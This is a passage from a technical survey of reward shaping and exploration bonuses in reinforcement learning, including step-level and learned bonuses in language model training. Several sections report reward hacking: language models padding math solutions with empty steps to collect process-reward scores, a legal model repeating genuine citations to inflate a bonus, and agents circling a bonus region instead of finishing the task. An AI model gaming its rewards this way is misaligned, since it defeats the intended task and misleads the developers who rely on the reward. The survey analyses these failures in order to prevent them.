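Growth of the correction with delay can't explain the result for GRM, since a delay of one step multiplies the amount subtracted by only 1.01. More likely, the agent learned too soon that the bonus had no net value. The adapted PIES did well at first, then declined as the bonus's weight approached zero and never recovered. From the halfway point on, the agent trained on the task reward alone, so the optimal policy was certainly the one for the original task, but the agent was moving away from it.

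There is less evidence that ADOPES improves on plain RND. ADOPES is one of three variants, and its p-value would not remain significant after correcting for testing all three. The RND baseline may also have been too weak, because Forbes and colleagues used the standard bonus weight of 1 and found signs that a lower weight works better. ADOPES with half the weight learned faster than the other versions, but Forbes and colleagues did not report results for plain RND at half the weight.

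### Shaping over what the agent knows

Lidayan and colleagues have a different objection. They think a bonus for information shouldn't be cancelled at the end of an episode, because what the agent learned is still useful in the next one. They instead make the potential depend on what the agent knows as well.

They describe learning itself as a decision problem. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, only how likely each one is. Its state consists of its physical state s and its history h, meaning everything it has observed since training began. A learning algorithm is then a policy: it maps what the agent has seen to the next action. The literature calls this a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. The value of a state splits into two parts:

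V\*(s, h) = [ V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀) ] + V\*(s, h₀)

where h₀ is the empty history. The bracket is the value of information, or how much more the agent can expect to earn because of what it has learned. The last term is the value of opportunity, or what the physical state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. A bonus for getting closer to a known goal signals opportunity, and counts and prediction errors signal information. The noisy television misleads the agent because its pictures are hard to predict but have no value as information.

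In this setting, a potential-based bonus takes the form

F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

where φ can be any function of the history, such as the number of different states visited so far.

#### The exact result

The first theorem concerns learning algorithms, judged by the total reward they receive in an unknown environment, including while they make early mistakes. A bonus leaves the set of best algorithms unchanged in every environment if and only if it has this form. The sufficiency proof uses the usual telescoping sum, which leaves only −φ(h₀).

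This applies directly to meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm trains an inner one to learn well. Lidayan and colleagues tested it on a choice between two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The inner agent has ten pulls and doesn't know which machine is which. Untrained agents switch too much, so they set the potential to the number of pulls on whichever machine had paid out first. Over ten runs, the outer algorithm found good strategies sooner with this potential and still reached the best one. When it received the same count directly as a bonus, it produced agents that kept pulling the first machine to pay out, even if that was the bad one.

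The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will end up with the best policy for its particular environment, because the best learning algorithm may reasonably stop exploring if the expected gain is too small.

#### The approximate result

In ordinary training, which looks for a good policy in a single environment, the guarantee is weaker. It requires a potential φ that has an upper limit and never falls, so for any small positive ε there is a training step after which φ rises by less than ε in total. From then on, the bonus can favour one policy over another by at most ε, so a policy that maximises the shaped return is within ε of the best task return. Nobody knows in advance when this step will come, and the guarantee does not apply before it.

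The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. Otherwise, once φ has levelled off at a positive value, an agent could avoid the small penalty on each step by ending the episode early. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end, but here φ must never fall. Lidayan and colleagues instead wait until the last step of a short episode, then apply all the bonuses, including these penalties, that the agent would have received had the episode run to full length.

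They ran three tests of this result:

- **A hundred levers.** One lever pays 10 and the rest pay nothing. With the number of different levers tried as the potential, a DQN agent tried more levers than without a bonus and then settled on the right one. A bonus for varied behaviour made it alternate between the right lever and others indefinitely.
- **Mountain Car.** A direct bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley taught the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting. The same distance as an ordinary potential was safe but didn't help, perhaps because the agent lost the bonus each time the car rolled back. A smoothed record of the greatest distance so far never falls, and with this as the potential the agent learned to reach the goal sooner.
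- **The noisy television.** Prediction error goes up and down, so they split Curiosity into two potentials. One is the error of a fixed model in the current state, and the other is the best accuracy the learned model has reached on a fixed set of transitions. The agent stopped watching television and found the reward sooner than without a bonus.

The last test somewhat favors the method. Lidayan and colleagues wrote the fixed model by hand, with an error of 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the rest, which made the potential rise toward the reward, much as a rough measure of progress would.

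### Which assumptions are likely to fail

| Method | Main assumptions | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 advice conversion | Potential starts at zero | Not the best policy, as Behboudian and colleagues showed |
| PIES | Enough training left after the advice has faded out | Best policy, once the weight is zero |
| PBIM and GRM | Episodes end; bonuses don't depend on later actions | Best policy |
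| ADOPS | Accurate value estimates; training doesn't settle on a tie | Best policy, at convergence |
| Potential over knowledge | Potential is bounded and never falls; episodes have equal length | Best learning algorithm exactly; best policy eventually and approximately |

The requirement that bonuses not depend on later actions is the easiest to meet, since counts and prediction errors satisfy it by construction. A programmer can still break it by accident, for example by waiting until an episode ends and dividing every bonus by the largest one in it. An early bonus then depends on what the agent did later.

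PBIM can fail even when every episode ends. It failed in Montezuma's Revenge, where every game ended, because the negative bonus that cancels the earlier ones was too large. A designer can foresee this problem by computing 1/γ^D, where D is the longest delay between a bonus and its cancellation. The usual test of the code still works here, which is to check that the discounted bonuses over each finished episode sum to zero.

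The assumption most likely to fail is that the value estimates are accurate. Designers use exploration bonuses when the task reward is rare, and an agent that has seen little task reward can't estimate task values well. Before the first success, its estimates may be the same for every action. No action is then rated worse than average, so ADOPS never lowers a bonus, and the agent would still receive the full bonus for watching a noisy television. If the estimates differ only by random error, ADOPS will correct an arbitrary subset of actions. ADOPES postpones the correction to give the estimates time to improve, but they won't improve if the agent spends that time watching the television.

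A designer can at least watch for this by logging how often the agent has received any task reward. If episodes are short, GRM with a delay of a few steps avoids the problem, since it uses no value estimates. If episodes are long and some measure of exploration progress never falls, such as the number of rooms discovered, a potential over knowledge is worth trying. The designer can plot that measure during training to see whether it has levelled off, since the guarantee only becomes meaningful from that point.

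## Setting, learning and retiring the weight

A bonus added to a task reward always has a weight, which is 1 if the designer doesn't choose one. The weight affects how the agent learns and, unless the bonus is potential-based, also helps determine which policy is best. A designer can fix the weight before training, lower it on a schedule, or have a program adjust it based on the agent's results on the task.

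### A fixed weight

A bonus can keep an agent from finishing its task even when it is smaller than the reward for finishing. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) gives an example on a small grid, where reaching the goal earns 100 and entering the centre earns a bonus of 50. An agent there can learn to circle around the centre and never reach the goal.

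Suppose γ is 0.99 and the goal is four steps from the centre, so that going straight there is worth 97. An agent that steps out of the centre and back in forever collects a bonus of 50 every second step, for a discounted total of about 2,490. Each detour delays the goal by two steps, which lowers its discounted value by 1.93, so a detour increases the agent's return whenever the bonus is above about 1.95. The weight would have to be below 0.04 to prevent this.

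A bonus can still be badly weighted when its average size matches that of the task reward. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave simulated robots a bonus for using little force in their joints, scaled to match the task reward. On the hopping robot, agents that simply added this bonus did far worse than agents that learned how much weight to give it.

As in the corridor, the weight multiplied by the extra bonus return an agent can earn by neglecting the task should be less than the task return it would lose. A designer who can't calculate the extra bonus return can estimate it by training one agent on the bonus alone and subtracting the bonus return of an agent that does the task. This estimate may be too low, because the first agent may not find the best way to collect the bonus, so the designer should set the weight lower to leave a safety margin.

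The weight on a potential-based bonus can still make learning noisier. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues worked out the effect on REINFORCE in the simplest case, a one-step episode from a single state. A positive potential increases the variance of the update if it exceeds twice a weighted average of the task reward. If that average is 1, a potential of 0.5 reduces the noise and a potential of 3 increases it.

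A weight that works on one task may fail on another. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) tried several weights for an RND exploration bonus on selected Atari games. A weight that made the bonus about as large as the task reward greatly improved results in James Bond but hurt them in Yars' Revenge. A large weight also unexpectedly did better than a small one in James Bond, where task rewards are easy to find.

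### Shrinking the weight to zero

If B is finite, the earlier bound on lost task return, wB, shrinks to zero as the weight does, no matter how bad the bonus is. In the corridor, the best policy is the right one again once the weight falls below 0.27.

*PhysEDA* lowers the weight along a cosine curve, from 1 to 0 over 200 epochs in one of its chip-design tasks. The weight is 0.85 after a quarter of the training, 0.5 halfway through and 0.15 after three quarters, so the bonus has most influence early on, while the agent's value estimates are poor. Although the bonus is potential-based, in a limited training run a strong one can still draw the agent towards layouts that the simulator scores badly.

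A changing weight can also break the cancellation of the potentials, just as a changing potential can. Bahrpeyma gives the correct form, which treats the weight as part of the potential:

F = γw_{k+1}Φ(s′) − w_kΦ(s)

None of the scheduled methods in Bahrpeyma's review uses it. If the weight falls slowly, the error is small, because over an episode it is at most the drop in weight times the largest potential. Changing the weight only between episodes removes the error.

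#### Habits that outlast the bonus

Reducing the bonus weight to zero restores the original task objective, but it does not undo the updates the agent made while the bonus was active. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) gives this warning alongside a proof that, once its linear schedule has ended, every policy's shaped return equals its task return.

Suppose an agent in the corridor has trained at w = 0.5 and paces between cells 2 and 3, stepping from cell 3 into the goal with a probability of only 0.001. When the bonus disappears, pacing earns nothing, but the agent rarely experiences anything better. In a standard policy-gradient method, the average update to an action's preference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the action's current probability. This factor is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.001 here, so at each visit to cell 3 the average update towards the goal is roughly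 250 times smaller than for an agent that had never seen the bonus. The agent can unlearn the pacing more easily if it still explores, but designers often reduce exploration over the same period.

Fading the bonus can work well if it happens before the habit is strong. In a 2022 simulation, Gupta and colleagues gave agents a misleading guess at the state values. An agent that added the guess to the reward at full strength got stuck, while one that reduced the guess's influence each time it repeated an action reached the goal. This kind of fading acts first on the actions the agent repeats most, which are the ones likely to become habits.

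A schedule can also end too early. This may have happened with the adapted PIES in Montezuma's Revenge, where the score fell as the weight approached zero. *LaGEA* (2025), a method for robot manipulation, therefore lowers the weight of its bonus, which comes from a vision-language model, as the agent's success rate rises. The agent receives this bonus only while it is failing, whereas some developers of language models give a bonus only for correct answers. A positive bonus that stops at success gives the agent a reason to delay success, so its weight has to be low by the time the agent can do the task.

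### Learning the weight

A designer can optimise the weight instead of writing a schedule for it. This creates a two-level problem. At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy with the highest shaped return. At the upper level, a second procedure adjusts the weight so that the resulting policy has a high task return.

The problem is well defined only if each weight leads to a single best policy, or to several with the same task return, as *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The corridor violates this condition at a weight of about 0.27, where walking to the goal and pacing are both best under the shaped reward but have task returns of 0.81 and 0. At any other weight, a small change doesn't alter the best policy, so the task return doesn't show whether to raise or lower the weight. Gradient methods can still work because an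 agent in training has a randomised policy, which changes gradually with the weight.

#### One update at a time

Hu, Wang and colleagues worked out how to estimate the gradient. The idea is easiest to see with a single weight. Let θ be the policy's parameters, α the learning rate, and g_R and g_F the directions that most increase the task return and the bonus return. One training step gives

θ′ = θ + α(g_R + w · g_F)

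A slightly higher weight would have moved θ′ further along g_F. The effect on the task return is therefore proportional to the dot product of g_F with the task gradient at θ′. The weight should rise if the bonus pushes the policy in a direction that improves the task return, and fall if that direction reduces it.

Their method can learn a separate weight for each combination of state and action. One version accounts only for the latest update, as above, and another also includes the effect of earlier updates. A third version gives the policy the weights as an input, so that the program can calculate the weights' effect directly.

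The formula also shows two cases where such a method can't help. If the agent has never received any task reward that distinguishes its actions, the task gradient is zero and the weight doesn't change. The starting weight then has to be good enough to get the agent to its first success. With a potential-based bonus and full returns, g_F is zero on average, so only noise would change the weight.

The method was tested on cart-pole, with a penalty of 1 for letting the pole fall and episodes of at most 200 steps. The bonus was harmful, subtracting 0.1 from the reward whenever the pole's lean decreased. Over 20 runs, agents that simply added this bonus did badly throughout training. The learned weights became negative, which turned the penalty into a reward for straightening the pole. With discrete pushes, two of the method's three versions then did better than agents without a bonus.

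A consistently wrong bonus is a fairly easy test because reversing its sign makes it useful. With random bonuses between −1 and 1, agents with learned weights and discrete pushes balanced the pole for about 150 steps, versus 170 for agents without a bonus. A single learned weight was faster than separate ones when the bonus was entirely good or entirely bad, but separate weights did better when it was helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left.

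#### Looking at the end of training

A single update may say little about where training will end. The method of Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, called BARFI, therefore trains the policy until its average update Δ is close to zero, then calculates how a small change in the reward's parameters φ would shift that end point. The policy has to move just enough to keep Δ at zero, which gives

dθ/dφ = −H⁻¹A

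where H describes how Δ changes with the policy's parameters and A how it changes with φ. Multiplying by the gradient of the task return shows how to adjust φ. Computing H⁻¹ exactly would be too expensive for a large network, so BARFI approximates it.

BARFI trains the agent on φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s)R + φ₃(s)F, where R is the task reward and F is the bonus. It learns the weights on both, φ₂ and φ₃, and an extra reward term, φ₁. Only the upper level, which evaluates the trained agent by R, is guaranteed to use R. On the grid with the bonus at the centre, BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre.

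The table compares BARFI with adding the bonus directly and with using it as a potential. The maximum score is 500 in cart-pole and about 1 in Mountain Car.

| Method | Cart-pole, helpful bonus | Cart-pole, harmful bonus | Mountain Car, helpful bonus | Mountain Car, bonus for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Added directly | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Used as a potential | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

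The last row is weaker evidence against potential-based bonuses than it looks, because the first three bonuses depended on the agent's action, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover them. The potential-based version, γF(s′, a′) − F(s, a), is look-ahead advice without its correction, so it penalised the actions the designer wanted to encourage. On cart-pole, the agent did badly with good advice and got a perfect score with bad advice.

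However, speed is a property of the state, so the last column probably has a different cause, which is that a state-based potential doesn't change the average policy update when full returns are used.

### Limiting the bonus when it costs task return

Chen and colleagues approached the problem as a constraint. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), looks for the highest shaped return among policies whose task return is as high as possible. A standard technique turns the constraint into a multiplier α, and the agent trains on

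(1 + α)R + F

A higher α gives the bonus less weight. Since nobody knows the highest possible task return, EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone for comparison. α rises when the policy trained with the bonus has the lower task return of the two, and falls when it has the higher. The two policies take turns collecting data, and each learns from the other's data, which works only while they behave similarly.

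EIPO was tested with the RND bonus on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. A fixed weight had an estimated 0.49 probability of scoring higher than no bonus, so the bonus made no overall difference. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of scoring higher than no bonus and a 0.59 probability of scoring higher than a linearly decreasing weight. In most games α rose during training, as a decreasing schedule assumes. In Carnival it fell late in training, and the score jumped at the same time.

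The gain came mainly from games where the bonus had been a distraction. In games where RND already helped, EIPO averaged 436, compared with 427 for a fixed weight with normalised task rewards, a difference far smaller than the margins of error. EIPO's results were also less consistent when it used the Curiosity bonus. If neither policy has found any task reward, their task returns are equal, so comparing them can't show whether the bonus needs more or less weight.

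### Retiring bonuses in language model training

The experiments with learned weights and constraints date from 2020 to 2023 and cover small control problems, simulated robots and video games. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a simpler rule to language models with 8 billion parameters. The task reward measures the quality of the final legal answer. Six bonuses reward features such as valid formatting, a neutral style and citations of real statutes.

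Only one bonus is active at a time, with a weight of 1. At regular intervals, the program scores the model on a separate development set. If the best score has not improved by a minimum amount over the last few evaluations, the program retires the bonus and restores the model to its best checkpoint from that bonus's period, including the optimiser's state. It then activates the next bonus. After the last one, training continues on the task reward alone. Restoring the checkpoint removes any habits the model acquired after that point, which lowering the weight on a schedule does not guarantee.

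These are the average scores on a benchmark of Chinese court cases, all starting from the same fine-tuned model:

| Further training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| Task reward only | 0.7684 |
| All six bonuses throughout | 0.7671 |
| Bonuses retired, no checkpoint restored | 0.7718 |
| Bonuses retired, best checkpoint restored | 0.7786 |

The full method gained about one point over the task reward alone. In a separate test that started from the untuned model, changing the order of the bonuses moved the score by up to 0.0064, so the 0.0068 gained by restoring checkpoints could be partly luck. The discarded steps also don't count towards the training budget, so the full method trains for longer than its stated budget.

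A second experiment gives clearer evidence that a bonus can stop being useful. It used only the bonus for genuine statutes, the share of a response's citations that refer to a real provision.

| Training | Bonus | Score for applying the law | Citations per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.18 |
| Bonus active throughout | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.46 |
| Bonus retired by the program | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.27 |

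With the bonus active throughout, the model learned to repeat genuine citations. A response that cites two genuine statutes and one invented one earns a bonus of 0.67. Repeating a genuine citation nine more times raises the bonus to 0.92, even though the invented statute is still there. The task score did not fall, so a program that retired the bonus only when that score fell would have kept it. The scheduler limited the repetition because it retires a bonus when progress stops. Counting each statute once would have removed this loophole.

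### A learned bonus on top of a reward model

In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) fixes the weight at 0.3 and learns the bonus. A small network scores each whole response. Before the main training, it learns from 64 auxiliary tasks to score preferred responses above rejected ones. The language model then trains on the sum of this score and the output of an ordinary reward model.

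Chu argues that the sum preserves the best policy because a penalty pushes the score towards potential-based form. In that form, the state is the text so far, and with γ = 1 the bonuses over a whole response add up to

φ(prompt and full response) − φ(prompt)

The method doesn't set the first term to zero, so the total still depends on the response. Any score for a whole response fits this form if the potential equals that score when the response is complete and zero before. The penalty can therefore be zero while the bonus changes which response is best. Chu acknowledges that the guarantee is exact only when the penalty is zero, but a zero penalty does not ensure that the guarantee holds.

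If the final potential were zero, the bonus would be the same for every response to a given prompt. Chu's main experiments use GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt, so such a bonus would have no effect. With the learned bonus, a judge model preferred the responses 90.8% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, up from 84.3%. The bonus must therefore have helped by changing what the model was rewarded for. It is better seen as a learned correction to the reward model, like a residual reward, and judged by whether people prefer the results.

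The paper's account of which parts matter is also unreliable. It says that removing one component causes the largest drop, about 3.7%, but it also reports a drop of about 5.5%.

### Noise and errors in the measured task return

Every method that uses results to adjust a weight or retire a bonus depends on the measured task return. If an agent succeeds half the time, its success rate over 20 episodes has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a program can easily raise a weight because of a few lucky episodes. Choosing repeatedly on the same development set also adds bias, because the program keeps the checkpoints that happened to score well on it. A final test on separate data shows how much of the gain was real.

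More episodes reduce the noise but don't correct a faulty measure. The NetHack agents that hallucinated the oracle, for example, collected the full task reward. A program that learned the weight from that reward could have increased it, because the bonus helped the agents survive long enough to use the trick.

Putting the learned weight inside a potential, in the form Bahrpeyma gives, would limit the damage from noise, because a badly chosen weight could slow training but not change which policies are best for R. The program would have to choose the weight by comparing how quickly copies of the agent learn, since such a bonus adds nothing to the policy gradient on average.

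## Adding step-level bonuses when training language models

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem in written steps. A program can compare the final answer with the known one and give a task reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This reward doesn't show which step went wrong. A process reward model can score every step, and the developer can add those scores to the task reward as a bonus.

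In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the problem plus the solution so far, and an action is the next step. Each step extends the text, so the only randomness is in what the model writes.

### Padding solutions to collect step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added the learned step-level bonus directly to the task reward. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and tested it on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

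To label each step of a sample solution automatically, a larger model with 7 billion parameters made eight attempts to finish the solution from that step. The step counted as correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. The process reward model learned to predict these labels, so its scores lie between 0 and 1. During training, a correct answer earned a reward of 5 and each step earned its score. A penalty kept the model being trained close to its original version.

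The table shows accuracy on MATH. "Greedy" means the model always writes the most likely next word, and "sampled" means it picks words at random according to their probabilities. Training lasted five epochs (passes through the training questions), and the figures are from the end of training unless the table gives an epoch.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
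| Correctness only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Plus a learned score for the whole solution | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Plus raw step scores, epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Plus normalised step scores, epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Plus normalised step scores, epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Plus clipped step scores | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Plus differenced step scores | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Plus clipped and differenced step scores | 31.44% | 28.20% |

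When trained on raw step scores, the model did worse after one epoch than before training, and it kept getting worse. Its solutions filled up with short, empty steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one solution to a problem about a number sequence, the sensible opening steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, while later steps such as "ready" and "nothing" scored 0.12 and 0.13. The solution's total reward was 146.42. A correct answer adds at most 5 and each step at most 1, so the solution had at least 142 steps.

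The process reward model gave the empty steps low but positive scores. At 0.13 each, 39 of them add up to more than the reward for a correct answer. The labelling method makes it hard to score such steps at zero, because an empty step doesn't stop the larger model from finishing the solution.

A short test would have missed the problem with the normalised scores. The model trained with them was about as accurate after two epochs as the one trained on correctness only, but after five it had collapsed. The learned score for the whole solution neither helped nor hurt. Gao and colleagues suggest that it had no information to add because an exact check of the answer was already available.

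Two common remedies for long outputs, penalizing length and dividing the scores by the number of steps, did not stop padding from raising the reward. Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions in three ways and compared the rewards. With the length penalty, adding nonsense or repeating a middle step could still raise the reward. Repeating the final sentence often enough raised it under both remedies.

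### Clipping and differencing

Clipping turns the bonus into a penalty for bad steps. With a threshold η, each step earns

min(score − η, 0)

If η is 0.5, for example, a step with a score of 0.9 earns nothing and a step with a score of 0.12 loses 0.38, so padding gains nothing. But only the length of the solution limits the total penalty. A correct solution with fourteen steps that each lose 0.38 has a total of 5 − 5.32 = −0.32, less than a wrong answer earns if none of its steps scores below η.

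Differencing sets each step's bonus to its score minus the next step's score, except that the last step gets no bonus and the one before it keeps its full score. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the bonuses are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, because the later scores cancel, so adding more steps can't increase the total.

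The main benefit of clipping and differencing was preventing the collapse. Using both also gave the best greedy accuracy, 0.86 percentage points above correctness alone. That is 43 more correct answers on the 5,000 test problems, about what chance could produce, but results on other models make a small real gain more likely. Gao and colleagues compared the two rewards on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The repaired bonus raised sampled accuracy on MATH for all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, and greedy accuracy for five.

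### How much differencing can cost

Differencing limits the harm a bad process reward model can do. Let p be the probability of a correct answer and c the expected score of the first step, which lies between 0 and 1. Leaving aside the penalty for straying from the original model, the expected total reward is

5p + c

The bonus has 1/5 the weight of the reward for a correct answer, and its return varies by at most 1. By the earlier bound wB, the policy with the highest total reward therefore has a probability of answering correctly that is at most 0.2 below the highest possible.

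The loss can reach 0.2 because the first step's score depends on what the model writes. Suppose one first step scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, while another scores 0.2 and leads to one 70% of the time. Their totals are 3.9 and 3.7, so the less accurate start gets the higher total. With an ordinary potential-based bonus, the only term left over is the potential of the problem itself, which the model can't influence. Differencing is closer to look-ahead advice, the version with potentials for actions. It uses minus the step's score as the potential but lacks the correction that look-ahead advice needs.

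The bound applies to a policy that maximises the total reward, but the training method doesn't quite maximise that total. It credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards, which Gao and colleagues show add up to the step's own score plus the reward for correctness. Every step, not only the first, therefore gets credit for its own score. The previous step's bonus subtracts the same score, but the update doesn't count this against the step that received the score.

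The losses can then add up. For example, suppose the model chooses five times between an easy step, which scores 1 but lowers the chance of a correct answer by 0.19, and a hard step, which scores 0 and doesn't lower it. The easy step gains 1 in score and loses 5 × 0.19 = 0.95 in expected correctness, so the update favours it every time. After five easy steps, the chance of a correct answer has fallen from 1 to 0.05. A policy that maximised the total would take the easy step only once and keep a chance of 0.81. The reported accuracies show no sign of losses on this scale, but the figure of 0.2 doesn't rule them out.

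A developer could restore the bound by deducting from each step's reward the score it subtracts from the previous step's bonus. But from the second step on, the remaining rewards would contain only the previous step's score, which the model can no longer change, so the bonus would influence only the first step.

### Why a potential-based bonus can cancel within a group

Many developers train language models with GRPO, which has no critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Basic GRPO gives every word of a response the same credit.

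Suppose a developer adds a potential-based bonus with γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end of each response. The bonuses over a whole response then add up to −Φ(prompt), whatever the response contains. If the prompt has a potential of 0.4 and one response out of four is correct, the rewards change from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to 0.6, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4. Subtracting the average turns both sets into 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, and both have the same standard deviation. The model therefore learns nothing from the bonus, even if the process reward model is perfect.

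If the potential at the end isn't zero, the bonus amounts to a score for the finished response, as in Chu's method, and can change which response is best.

To get anything out of a true potential-based bonus, the developer has to give credit to single steps. There are two ways to do this:

- **Credit each step with all the bonuses from there to the end.** These add up to minus the potential of the text before the step, which is only a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged.
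- **Credit each step only with its own bonus.** This is the potential after the step minus the potential before it. The second part is again a baseline, but the first depends on the step, so the average update changes.

Only the second way can teach the model something that the task reward doesn't already contain. It also gives up the guarantee, because the potentials of later steps no longer cancel those of earlier ones.

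### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, credit each step with its own bonus. Their potential is the probability that a second model, the prover, would reach the right answer from the text so far. If a step raises this probability from 30% to 50%, its bonus is 0.2, and a step that lowers it has a negative bonus. The credit for a step is

Q(s, a) + α · A_prover(s, a)

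where Q is the trained model's own chance of success after the step, A_prover is the change in the prover's chance and α is the weight.

The prover has to differ from the model in training. If they were the same, the credit would be

Q + α(Q − V) = (1 + α)Q − αV

where V is the model's chance of success before the step. V acts as a baseline, so the average update would be the same as for correctness alone, only larger by a factor of 1 + α.

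The prover's strength also matters. Setlur and colleagues consider provers that make K attempts with a given model and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows this probability for two possible next steps, A and B.

| Prover | Success after A | Success after B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
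| Best of 4 attempts | 34% | 76% | 42 points |
| Best of 32 attempts | 97% | 100% | 3 points |

A moderately strong prover separates the two steps better than the model itself does. A very strong prover succeeds after either step, and one that is too weak fails after both, so neither does much to separate them.

Strong provers cause a second problem if the bonus is their chance of success rather than the change in that chance. A strong prover is still likely to succeed after a step that only restates the question, so that step earns a large bonus without making progress. When Setlur and colleagues trained models on such a bonus, the models learned to only rephrase the question.

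They also proved a lower bound on how much one update improves the model. The bound rises with the variation in the prover's ratings of the model's possible steps and falls if the prover and the model rank those steps very differently. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time after step A and 50% after step B, while the prover succeeds 40% of the time after A and 80% after B. With α = 1, the update favours B, since 0.5 + 0.8 is more than 0.6 + 0.4. The model then takes the step after which it succeeds less often, although B might become the better choice if the model learned to continue the way the prover does.

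The main experiments used Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. For both models, adding the progress bonus raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over rewarding correctness alone, and training reached the same accuracy in about one-sixth as many iterations. A developer also has to train the network that predicts progress, which requires sampling many continuations of partial solutions.

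The 2-billion-parameter model from before reinforcement learning was the better of two provers for training both models. Both soon became stronger than this prover, yet they kept improving. A good prover therefore doesn't have to be a better problem solver than the model it helps train, as long as it reacts differently to good and bad steps.

Much of the benefit seems to come from exploration. Training on correctness alone gives every step of a failed solution the same negative credit, while the progress bonus gives a useful step credit even if a later mistake makes the final answer wrong. Training the smaller model on correctness alone also made its solutions less varied, and given 64 or more attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning. At every number of attempts up to 128, the version trained with the progress bonus solved a share of problems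 over 7 percentage points higher than the version trained on correctness alone.

Differencing subtracts the next step's score and the progress bonus subtracts the previous one, but both credit a step with its own score, apart from terms the step can't change and the special treatment of the last step. They differ more in what the score measures. Gao and colleagues labelled a step as correct if a larger model succeeded at least once in eight attempts, which is equivalent to using a very strong prover. This may partly explain why their gains were smaller, but the two teams also used different models and training data, so we can't tell from the results.

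### Scoring a solution by its worst step

The padding problem arises because step scores add up. A developer can avoid this by using the lowest step score as the bonus for the whole solution, since adding a step can never raise the minimum. In the padded solution to the sequence problem, this bonus would be at most 0.12.

The bonus lies between 0 and 1, so with a weight of 1 on the bonus and 5 on the task reward, a policy that maximises the total again loses at most 0.2 in the probability of a correct answer. This bound fits the training method better here than with differencing. If every step of a solution gets the same credit, the average update follows the total reward, so small losses at single steps don't build up unnoticed. The bonus also varies between responses to the same prompt, so GRPO doesn't cancel it.

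Using the minimum step score may teach the model to skip difficult steps or merge several into one, because a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. The minimum is also sensitive to scoring errors. If the process reward model wrongly gives 5% of good steps a low score, and these errors are independent, a flawless solution of twenty steps has a 64% chance of receiving at least one low score. If the developer credits all steps equally, the bonus also doesn't identify the weakest step. Crediting only that step would restore this information, but the bound might again not hold for the trained model.

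### A diversity bonus for correct answers only

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for solving a problem in different ways. Its method, DIVER, samples eight responses to each prompt and measures how much each one differs from the other seven. One measure compares the wording, and another calculates the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response.

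The paper presents the bonus as potential-based, with the diversity of the text so far as the potential, and includes a proof that the best policies stay the same. But the potential at the end isn't zero. The paper's own sum over a response comes to

γ^T · d(response)

where d is the diversity of the finished response and T its length. This is simply a bonus for diversity, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

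The training rule departs further from the theorem. It caps the diversity at 0.65 and multiplies it by a weight that starts at 0.1 and decreases during training. It gives the bonus only to correct responses.

This gate provides some of the protection that the theorem doesn't. A wrong response earns 0, while a correct one earns between 1 and 1.065. A model that can answer a problem correctly every time can't gain by giving wrong answers. A wrong response may make the other seven look more diverse, but this adds at most 7 × 0.065 = 0.455 to their rewards, less than the 1 lost by being wrong. The gated bonus still changes which correct solutions are best, so it also changes the set of optimal policies.

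A real model can't perfect its answers to every problem at once, so training might still trade some accuracy for diversity. But if the best possible accuracy is p\*, a policy that maximises the shaped reward has an accuracy of at least p\*/1.065, or about 94% of p\*.

The small weight limits the bonus's influence only in groups that contain both correct and wrong responses, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When all eight responses are correct, their rewards differ only in the bonus. If four have a bonus of 0.03 and four have 0.05, the credits after normalising are −1 and +1, and halving the weight does not change them. On problems the model has already mastered, diversity is therefore the entire training signal, and reducing the weight does not weaken that signal until the weight reaches zero.

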